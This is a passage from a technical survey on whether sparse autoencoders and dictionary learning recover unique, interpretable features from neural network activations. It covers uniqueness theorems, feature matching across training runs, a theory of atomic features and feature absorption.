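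Hillar and Sommer guarantee enough variety by including every combination of k atoms. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random samples of each combination make the coding unique with probability one. With 1,000 atoms and three active at a time, that requires 665 million samples. With 16,384 atoms and 32 active, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations, so no collection of text could cover them. Samples in these numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that much less data seems to be enough in computer experiments.

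When the conditions hold, any algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly from k-sparse codes has found the original dictionary, so exact reconstruction is enough to show that a dictionary is correct, unlike in the earlier cases. The theorems don't guarantee that an algorithm will achieve this. Dictionary learning is typically non-convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum.

Even the right dictionary can look meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed small patches of natural images to half their size. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But correlating each atom's coefficients with the original patches revealed the edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so the codes were right even though the atoms were unreadable. They conclude that visible structure in a dictionary should not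 be the only criterion of success. The same reasoning supports interpreting an SAE feature from the inputs that activate it, since the numbers in its atom are just as opaque.

#### Fewer samples, stronger assumptions

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove uniqueness from far less data, but they assume a square, invertible dictionary, with exactly as many atoms as dimensions. They also assume that each source is active independently of the others, with the same probability. Under these assumptions, on the order of K·log K samples determine a dictionary of K atoms with high probability. For 1,000 atoms, that is about 6,900 samples, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

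The proof uses each source's coefficients across all the samples. Because the dictionary is invertible, the coefficients of any rival atom are a fixed mixture of the true sources' coefficients. If each source is active on 1% of inputs, a mixture of two is active on almost 2%, so the sparsest mixtures are the sources themselves. The argument fails when two sources nearly always occur together, because a mixture of them is hardly denser than either one.

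Spielman and colleagues also give an algorithm that provably finds the answer in reasonable time if no more than about √K sources are active on an average input. It needs more data, on the order of K²·log²K samples, but this still improves on classical ICA, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. For superposition, though, requiring a square dictionary is a serious restriction. With more atoms than dimensions, the true coefficients are generally no longer linear mixtures of the neurons' readings, so the proof no longer applies.

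*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) gives an approximate guarantee for that case. Its algorithm estimates the atoms, finds a code for each sample by penalizing the size of the coefficients, and then re-estimates the atoms from the signs of those coefficients. The error in the first estimate shrinks towards zero if the number of samples grows faster than the number of atoms and the codes are sparse enough.

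### Sparse sources behind a trained classifier

These theorems assume that activation vectors are already sums of atoms. Zhou and Klindt connect the theorems to training. Their Theorem 4.4 starts with source variables z, and the label depends on z only through n′ combinations A\*z, where n′ can be smaller than the number of sources, n. The theorem assumes that the sources are k-sparse, A\* has a spark above 2k, the layer has at least n′ dimensions, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

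The part of the activation vector that the readout uses is Az, with UA = W\* = U\*A\*, by the earlier theorem on linear identifiability. U\* maps different values of the n′ combinations to different class scores. If Az = 0, then U\*A\*z = UAz = 0, and hence A\*z = 0. So A\* sends to zero every vector that A does. The two matrices have the same rank, so they send exactly the same vectors to zero. The spark depends only on which vectors these are, so A has the same spark as A\*, and only one k-sparse z can have produced a given Az.

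Theorem 4.4 only partly explains why SAEs succeed, because it covers only the first of the two problems. Zhou and Klindt offer it as an explanation of that success, but the researcher still has to learn A from the activation vectors. Learning A takes the variety of combinations that Hillar and Sommer require, a condition that Theorem 4.4 does not include.

In their experiment, Zhou and Klindt used 16 non-negative sources, with one, two or three active at a time, a layer with eight dimensions, and 64 classes. As the loss approached its minimum, the vectors that A sends to zero came to match those of A\*. With A supplied, a standard sparse-coding method recovered the sources almost perfectly, while a dense linear decoder explained only about half of their variance, as expected with eight dimensions for 16 sources. Dictionary learning, which also had to estimate A, reached a correlation with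 the true sources of about 0.86 when one source was active, and the correlation fell notably as more became active.

Ambiguity is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. Any eight columns of a random 8 × 16 matrix are independent with probability one, so the spark is 9, well above the required 6. Three active sources can form 560 combinations, and 5,000 training samples provide about nine of each, while the uniqueness theorem requires four. The correct answer was very probably the only exact one, but the algorithm missed it, even with a single active source. The network in this test was linear by construction, so the test confirms the argument about A and A\* but does not show that a nonlinear network would represent the sources linearly.

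### What a sparse autoencoder recovers

Dictionary learning solves a separate optimization problem for each code, whereas an SAE has to compute its code in one step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the limitations this creates. In the paper's model, each source is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no offsets and no penalty on the size of the coefficients. If the atoms come in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as they do in the toy models of superposition, the true atoms are an optimal choice of weights, but the codes can still be wrong.

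In their first example, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the sources have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second source, the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. No method could do better from this activation vector alone, because the second and third sources mostly cancel and the SAE's code rebuilds the vector exactly with two atoms, while the true code uses three.

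The encoder causes part of the error in the second example, where three atoms are 120 degrees apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation vector unchanged, and the sparsest exact non-negative code is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE instead returns 0.3, 0 and 0, missing the second source, which a better search would have found.

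Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears as S approaches 1. The SAE then recovers the sources, and if it has exactly as many units as there are sources, the optimal weights are unique up to order. This happens because almost every input with an active source has only one, so no other source interferes with it. This requires very high sparsity. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, and at most 1% of the inputs with an active source may have two or more. Each source could then be active on only about one input in 50,000, and 98% of all inputs would have no active source. Language-model SAEs are built on a quite different assumption, since they commonly use 32 or more atoms per input.

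SAEs used in practice also have offsets and separate encoder weights, and an offset can suppress moderate interference, so the analysis doesn't prove that they make the same errors. But no design can restore what has cancelled out in the activation vector. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to the reconstruction error of neurons that mix many sources.

#### A guarantee for several active sources

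Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, obtain a positive result without requiring one source at a time. They assume non-negative coefficients and four further conditions, for a large number n of sources:

- The number of active sources per input stays below a fixed limit as n grows.
- A source that is present has, on average, a coefficient that is not negligible.
- Of the inputs that contain one source, the share that also contain any particular other source is much smaller than 1/√n.
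- The cosine between any two atoms approaches zero as n grows.

The third condition rules out broad features as well as closely associated ones. With 10,000 sources, 1/√n is 1%, so "French text" would have to make up much less than 1% of the collection, even if it were independent of "tennis".

Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the data determine a smallest set of atoms, up to a small error, even if the researcher doesn't know how many there are. A larger rival dictionary may split an atom into several, but some combination of these recovers the original. Their result covers only rivals that meet the same four conditions, whereas Hillar and Sommer's allows rivals with any geometry.

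A second theorem gives conditions under which training a simplified SAE will probably find the atoms. The SAE's neurons start in random directions, and each fires only when its reading exceeds a fixed threshold. Each training step moves a neuron towards a weighted sum of the activation vectors on which it fires. A neuron that starts unusually close to one atom fires more readily on inputs containing that atom's source, so training moves it closer to that atom. If the atoms are random Gaussian vectors, and the sources are strong enough and occur with similar frequency, then with high probability, after a fixed number of steps, every atom has at least one neuron whose cosine similarity with it is close to 1.

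With three equally strong sources per input and neurons that fire on 1% of inputs, the proof requires roughly a million neurons per source. The theorem does not cover neurons that start far from every atom, so most of these neurons could be illegible without contradicting it. In simulations, a few neurons per source were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an effect that their proof leaves out: once one neuron has learned an atom, the reconstruction error no longer contains that atom, so the other neurons can learn something else.

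The limit on co-occurrence also appears to matter in practice. In a simulation with 256 sources in 48 dimensions, the share of atoms recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n (about 6% for n = 256).

### Checking the assumptions on a real network

For a language model, the researcher can examine the learned dictionary and its codes but not the sources.

| Assumption | Used by | Can a researcher check it? |
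|---|---|---|
| At most k sources are active per input | All these results, in some form | No. The number of active atoms in an SAE depends on its sparsity rule |
| Spark above 2k | Hillar and Sommer; Zhou and Klindt | For the learned dictionary, through the largest cosine, but the bound is usually too weak |
| Varied combinations of sources | Hillar and Sommer | In the learned codes, though covering every combination is impossible for large dictionaries |
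| Independent sources | Spielman and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Only for the learned coefficients |
| Co-occurrence far below 1/√n | Chen and colleagues | In the learned codes, but the true n is unknown |
| Nearly perpendicular atoms | Chen and colleagues | For the learned atoms. The true atoms are out of reach |
| At least n′ dimensions | Zhou and Klindt | No, because n′ is unknown |
| Lowest possible loss | Zhou and Klindt | No. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on natural text |

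All of these depend on the assumption that a sparse process generated the data. Zhou and Klindt call this assumption the largest gap in their theory and suspect that no amount of data will settle whether it is true.

Because uniqueness is a property of the data, a researcher can establish it by checking the learned dictionary and codes. If these rebuild the data exactly and satisfy the conditions of Hillar and Sommer, then any other exact coding with the same number of atoms, and no more of them active at once, must be the same. This includes the true coding, if it is within those limits.

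Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error and are trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theory to cover both problems. It shows that some or all of the atoms can be recoverable from noisy data, even if the spark condition fails, the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary, or the number of combinations in the data grows only polynomially. It also provides a procedure that can confirm that a proposed dictionary is unique to within the noise, though not that the true sources are few enough for the result to apply to them.

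## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

A researcher can test the statistical identifiability of SAEs by training two on the same activation vectors, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and comparing their dictionaries. If the dictionaries contain different features, they can't both be the complete list of true features. The same comparison works for SAEs of different sizes or SAEs trained on different texts. The result always depends on the criterion for counting two atoms as the same.

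### Matching atoms

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 17 in one run need not correspond to atom 17 in the next. Researchers therefore pair atoms by cosine similarity, which is 1 for atoms that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common cutoff is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. This is stricter than it may sound, because two random directions in a layer with 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

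Suppose two dictionaries have two atoms each, with these cosines between them:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The simplest rule pairs each atom with its closest counterpart. Both a₁ and a₂ then go with b₁, and both pass the cutoff. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because this gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while the other pairing gives 1.0. Only a₂ then passes the cutoff. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) look for the largest number of one-to-one pairs above the cutoff, which is one here. Their stricter alternative accepts a pair only if neither atom has another candidate above the cutoff. It accepts none here, because b₁ has two candidates.

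The same two dictionaries can therefore be said to share two atoms, one or none. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that on real SAEs, it usually matters little whether features are matched to their closest counterpart or by the Hungarian algorithm. It can matter more whether a study compares only the atoms or also the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, and whether it reports an average cosine or the share of features above a cutoff.

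### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across the two SAEs, once by comparing atoms and once by comparing encoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

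The cosines formed two groups, one from features that matched closely and one from features with no real counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans. In a pair with an alignment of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often", and in a pair at 0.75, both respond to percentage signs. In a pair at 0.10, one feature responds to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and the other to characters inside longer words. A low cosine therefore usually means that the two features are different, not that one is a slightly inaccurate copy of the other.

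When Paulo and Belrose trained with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a run were orphans, with no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. Many orphans are easy to describe, so someone who labels the features of only one run will miss some readable features that appear in others.

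The features that fired most often tended to appear in every run, and the rarest tended to be orphans, which appear in only one. But many orphans fired more often than features found in all nine runs. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active atoms, and rose when they trained longer. On GPT-2, SAEs that penalize the total size of the coefficients agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs.

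### Different dictionary sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement, with 94% of features having a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size. The study used GPT-2 Small and the older SAE design with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that both choices favour agreement. The matching rule should also favour it, because it was looser and required only a cosine above 0.7.

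Leask and colleagues mainly compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature can be divided further. If SAEs found such a set, enlarging the dictionary should eventually add no new features. To test this, they trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on the same layer and "stitched" them together by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one.

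If inserting a feature into the smaller SAE lowers the reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined sum now counts it twice. For GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the closest atom in the smaller dictionary separated the two cases fairly well. For Gemma 2 2B, the best cutoff was 0.4, so the usual 0.7 cutoff doesn't suit every model.

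Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding these 657 features to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete and not just coarser.

Larger dictionaries also contained features that resembled several atoms of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues examined these with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the other SAE's 49,152 atoms. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked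 the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This is evidence that many features of large SAEs can be broken into smaller parts, but it doesn't show that those parts fully account for the features, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

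### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Position* that the right design can make SAEs largely consistent and that researchers should require consistency. If features change from run to run, other groups cannot reproduce a finding about them, and every new SAE needs new labels. Consistency matters even more when a developer trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features, because outsiders can't check the features against the data. Methods that steer a model by changing one feature also assume that the feature is well defined.

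Their measure is the average cosine after Hungarian matching. For two dictionaries of K atoms, with π(i) as the partner of atom i,

PW-MCC = (1/K) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) measures how closely the features of separately trained dictionaries match. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from order, scale and sign. Song and colleagues report a value of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. They also report that features that are more consistent across dictionaries have more similar descriptions.

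An average cosine of 0.80 and a shared portion of 42% measure different things, but that doesn't explain the whole gap between them. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, the average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was below 0.72. Dictionary size probably explains much of the remaining difference. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues obtained an average cosine of 0.813 for the same model with 4,096 atoms, an eighth as many as Paulo and Belrose used.

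Results also conflict on which SAE design is more consistent. In artificial data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three active at a time, Song and colleagues found that a TopK SAE reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true atoms, while a standard SAE with a penalty reached 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite order on GPT-2. One possible reason is that the TopK SAE in the artificial test had the correct number of atoms and the correct k, and nobody knows either value for a language model. Song and colleagues also attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose's description indicates TopK.

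In the artificial test, the more closely runs matched each other, the more closely they matched the truth. This supports using agreement between runs as a substitute for agreement with the truth, but only where the assumptions behind the SAE are correct. If those assumptions are wrong, runs can agree perfectly because they share the same error.

Song and colleagues base their theoretical argument for TopK on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. TopK makes the codes k-sparse by construction, and training reduces the reconstruction error. For the spark condition, they rely on a "round trip", in which encoding the vector Dz should return z. If this holds for every k-sparse code, the condition follows, because Dz = Dz′ then implies z = z′. But perfect reconstruction guarantees the round trip only for codes the encoder produces, and it can hold for those codes even if the dictionary contains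 small sets of linearly dependent atoms. The theorem's requirement that the codes use varied combinations of atoms also remains to be shown.

Even without a guarantee, agreement between runs is worth measuring. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error and present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

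### The same atoms with different codes

Song and colleagues compare dictionaries, but a feature also includes its coefficients. Nelson and colleagues show that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns continuous k-sparse encoders that use all of a dictionary's atoms. It states that there is a dictionary for which every such encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different atoms on a set of inputs with positive probability.

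The three atoms in the plane from the previous section show how this can happen. The vector (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2·d₃. Given this vector, two encoders with the same dictionary could activate different atoms, one "tennis" and "French text", the other "tennis" and "French text about tennis". The dictionary similarity would be 1, but the overlap of active atoms would be 1/3, because only "tennis" of the three atoms is active in both. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them, so Nelson and colleagues also measured the overlap in trained SAEs.

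#### An isometry condition for the codes that occur

The restricted isometry property would rule out this ambiguity but is impractical to check, so Nelson and colleagues relax it to cover only the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. For almost every pair of independent inputs, their approximate restricted isometry property applies the same inequality only to codes that use atoms active on at least one of the two inputs.

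Theorem 3.6 applies to two SAEs that meet this condition and have a small reconstruction error on almost every input. For each atom, the data must also include pairs of inputs that have only that atom in common, and the coefficients must vary enough within each combination of atoms. The dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs then agree up to order and sign, within errors that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Hillar and Sommer's guarantee requires far more variety in the data.

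The condition also leads to a computable score. For atoms of length one, Nelson and colleagues take the table of inner products between the atoms in S and average the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. This equals the sum of the squared cosines between different atoms, divided by the number of atoms in S. Perpendicular atoms score 0, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions score about 79/768, or 0.10. The TopK SAE on Pythia scored 0.183. Adding the score to the training loss as a penalty brought a signed version of the SAE down to 0.114, close to the random value. The score is an average, but the theorem depends on the worst case.

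#### Signed coefficients and a better encoder

Nelson and colleagues made two further changes, one of which was to use the AbsTopK rule. TopK SAEs normally allow only positive coefficients, so a dictionary often contains both an atom and its near opposite, which wastes capacity and violates the conditions for unique codes. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, so one atom can replace the pair.

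The second change concerns the encoder, which normally computes all its scores in a single step. A multi-step encoder starts from z⁽⁰⁾ = 0 and repeats

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = AbsTopK(Mz⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

five times, where M is a learned matrix. The term with M lets the encoder revise each score in light of the atoms it has already selected. This could correct errors like the missed source in Cui and colleagues' example with atoms 120 degrees apart.

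In tests on Pythia-160M, each SAE had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time. The last column shows the overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard search procedure, replaces the SAE's encoder and computes the codes using the learned dictionary.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active atoms | Overlap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
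| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| The same with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share roughly 23 of the 40 atoms each activates on an input. Signed coefficients raise this to about 31. The isometry penalty helps the search procedure but makes the SAE's own codes less stable. The multi-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes, so a researcher who selected an SAE by its error would choose the least reproducible of the four.

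The gain from signed coefficients may not generalize. On activations from the image model DINOv2, signed coefficients barely changed the overlap, from 0.519 to 0.524. The isometry penalty did help there, raising the overlap to 0.585.

On artificial data, the multi-step encoder was almost perfect, with a dictionary similarity of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues infer that poor optimization explains its weakness on real activations. But the artificial data came from a true dictionary with exactly sparse codes. If language-model activations have no such dictionary behind them, a more flexible encoder may do worse because it has a larger number of equally good solutions available. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, and neither can Theorem 3.6, because real reconstruction errors are too large.

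### Why runs disagree

#### Solutions where training can stop

One explanation for disagreement is that training stops at different imperfect solutions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two sources, (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one of which is active at a time. The SAE also has two atoms, but the first fires for both sources and the second never fires. The first atom can do no better than reconstruct both inputs as (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each. Changing only its encoder weights or only its direction does not reduce the error. The second atom could remove the error, but training on reconstruction error does not update it because it never fires.

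Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that such solutions are common. If some encoder can divide the sources into groups so that at least one atom responds to several sources, there is a partial minimum that matches that division. Different starting weights could therefore lead to different groupings. The proof assumes sparsity so extreme that inputs with several active sources hardly matter. Even at a partial minimum, changing the encoder and the dictionary together may reduce the error, so training does not always get stuck there.

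Tang and colleagues also find solutions with no reconstruction error that recover none of the true atoms, so better optimization alone would not be enough to recover them. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some atoms to directions known in advance. In artificial data, this raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the other atoms from 84.9% to 87.6%. For real data, they used the average activation vectors of labelled image classes as the known directions. They measured how well chosen directions were recovered, but not how much dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree.

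#### The limits of more data

If disagreement were only sampling noise, more data would remove it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that if the best solution is unique and training finds it, SAEs trained on a full data set and on a random fraction of it converge to the same features as both samples grow. More data brings SAEs closer to the best solutions for the whole distribution, but if there are several, two SAEs can still converge to different ones.

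Their experiments compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. As training data increased, the proportion of features shared with the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for a standard SAE. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 to 50 million vectors, so a flat error curve does not mean that the features have stopped changing.

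These percentages do not measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began with the same random weights. If so, runs that began with different weights would probably agree less.

#### Concepts with several dimensions

Some disagreements may concern only how an SAE divides a space that every run finds. A concept might occupy a plane rather than a single direction. The days of the week may be an example, since Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of GPT-2 features traced a cycle for weekday names. Three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any vector in the plane using at most two atoms with positive coefficients, and so can three atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, neither set is better.

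Each atom in the second set has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the first, so none would count as shared at a cutoff of 0.7, even though the two sets span the same plane. A measure that ignores signs, like that of Song and colleagues, would give a perfect score, because each atom in one set is the opposite of an atom in the other. The features would still differ, because opposite atoms with positive coefficients fire on different inputs.

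Ghosh and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real SAEs, with unstable features clustering in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. For such concepts, the subspace is a better candidate for the identifiable part than any single atom in it.

#### Tying atoms to the data

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require each atom to lie in the convex hull of the data. Each atom is therefore a weighted average of activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This constraint resembles the separability condition for non-negative factorisation but is looser, because an atom need not coincide with a data point. It rules out dictionaries whose atoms lie far from anything the network produces.

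Nelson and colleagues report that the restriction made dictionaries more stable, measured by the cosine similarity between them. Given their own results, this doesn't establish that the codes were stable too. Song and colleagues warn that the restriction may also limit what the dictionary can represent. Within a plane like the one above, many sets of atoms can still lie in the convex hull.

### A theory of atomic features

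Peng and colleagues propose that the disagreements are compatible with a single underlying set of features. They assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation vector is exactly Az, where A is a dictionary of M atoms and z has at most K nonzero coefficients, all positive. They also assume that A satisfies the lower bound of the restricted isometry property.

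Their uniqueness theorem compares A with every rival dictionary that also describes the data exactly and satisfies the same isometry condition. It reaches three conclusions:

- A rival with M atoms and at most K active per input is the same dictionary, apart from order.
- No rival can use fewer than K atoms per input at most, however large it is.
- A rival with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K atoms on some inputs.

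Hillar and Sommer's theorem gives only the first of these, because it fixes both the size of the dictionary and the sparsity of the codes. The third means that removing even one atom would double the length of the longest codes. A larger dictionary that uses K or more atoms per input is still possible.

The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The varying strengths make combined atoms inefficient. If "tennis" and "French text" were always either absent or present at full strength, an extra atom for "French text about tennis" would shorten some codes. When their strengths vary, that atom fits only one ratio between them. The requirement that every combination occur is unrealistic for text, as is Hillar and Sommer's requirement.

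#### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom, and they reconstruct the data only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. A dictionary of size m then recovers atom i, to any chosen accuracy, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

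where the constant C depends on the accuracy but not on m or M. The dictionary's loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible, its sparsity must match K, and no atom may always occur together with another. A second theorem relaxes the last condition for hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "jazz", always occurs with a broader one, such as "music".

So as a dictionary grows, it should recover more atoms, starting with the most common. But the guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number takes a dictionary four times as large. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations than the theory guarantees.

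If the principle holds, many features of a small SAE should recur in every larger one, SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets, and sufficiently large SAEs should contain both broad features and their more specific versions.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 90 million texts for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison. Of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes. Matching features by when they fired instead of by direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

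For the second prediction, they divided the data in several ways, for instance by separating data sets based on Wikipedia from the rest. SAEs with 16,384 atoms shared between 26% and 59% of their features. PCA directions from the same collections matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Changing the data is a more informative test than changing the seed. PCA has a unique solution on any one data set (if the variances differ), so its directions would match perfectly across seeds, but they change with the data much more than SAE features do.

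The third test used categories known in advance: letter prefixes, places and biological species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms recovered these categories best at every level of their hierarchies. Recovery of the prefix "a" worsened as the dictionary grew and then improved. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active atoms as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity setting may have caused it.

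#### Whether the results conflict

Peng and colleagues took their cutoff of 0.7 from Paulo and Belrose, but they use a less strict rule for direction matches. They compare only the atoms, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder weights to match closely and each feature to have the same partner in both matchings. When comparing dictionaries of different sizes, Peng and colleagues also take the easier direction, looking for counterparts of 4,096 features in a dictionary that may be 32 times as large. Even if every feature had a counterpart, one-to-one matching would leave 97% of a dictionary that size without a partner. Leask and colleagues looked in the smaller dictionary for counterparts of the larger one's features, so the new features they found are consistent with the old ones persisting.

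The networks also differ. An embedding model's vector summarizes a whole text, whereas Paulo and Belrose's SAEs decompose a language model's activations at each token. Features for topics may well be more stable than features for punctuation or word fragments.

The falling overlap in larger SAEs does not refute the theory either. In the 1/i² example, quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number of atoms that every run is guaranteed to find but halves their share of the dictionary, so two larger runs could have more features in common and still have a lower percentage of overlap. The frequent orphans that Paulo and Belrose found are harder to explain, because the most common atoms are the ones that should recur. These orphans may be mixtures of several atoms, which Peng and colleagues expect in small dictionaries, or training may have ended too far from the best solution for the principle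 to apply. If frequent orphans persisted in much larger, well-trained SAEs with a suitable k, they would count against the theory.

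## How the best sparse dictionary can depart from human categories

Runs disagree partly because training sometimes stops at a poor solution. But even the best possible solution could contain features that people would misread, because the training objective doesn't refer to human categories. When one category contains another, the code that best meets this objective may match neither category.

### A broad feature and a narrower one inside it

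Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" by a direction a and the word "short" by a direction b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. Since "short" starts with S, b never occurs without a. Suppose also that a is present on 25% of inputs and b on 5%.

The obvious dictionary has the atoms a and b. An alternative replaces b with the merged atom m = (a + b)/√2, which also has length one.

| Input | Share of inputs | Code with atoms a and b | Code with atoms a and m |
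|---|---|---|---|
| Words without S | 75% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Other words with S | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. For "short", the first uses two atoms with coefficients that add up to 2, while the second uses one atom with a coefficient of 1.41. Averaged over all inputs, the merged atom lowers the sum of the coefficients from 0.30 to 0.27 and the number of active atoms from 0.30 to 0.25. The second dictionary therefore scores better whether the objective penalizes the size of the coefficients or the number of active atoms.

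In the second dictionary, the atom a fires on "sun" and "sister" but not on "short". Someone who looked at the inputs that activate it would label it "starts with S", which fits all of those inputs but wrongly predicts that a fires on "short". This is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature replaces a broad one on inputs where both apply.

The example violates separability because b never occurs alone. The second atom can therefore point anywhere between m and b, and the dictionary will still reconstruct every input exactly. Penalizing the total size of the coefficients selects m. The merged dictionary is also the only two-atom dictionary that needs at most one atom per input. Every perfectly trained run would return it, so it is statistically identifiable, but people would still misread one of its two features.

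Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and produced it in a simulation with the same frequencies. They trained an SAE with four atoms on four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the SAE learned the merged atom, and the common feature's atom did not fire when the rarer feature was present.

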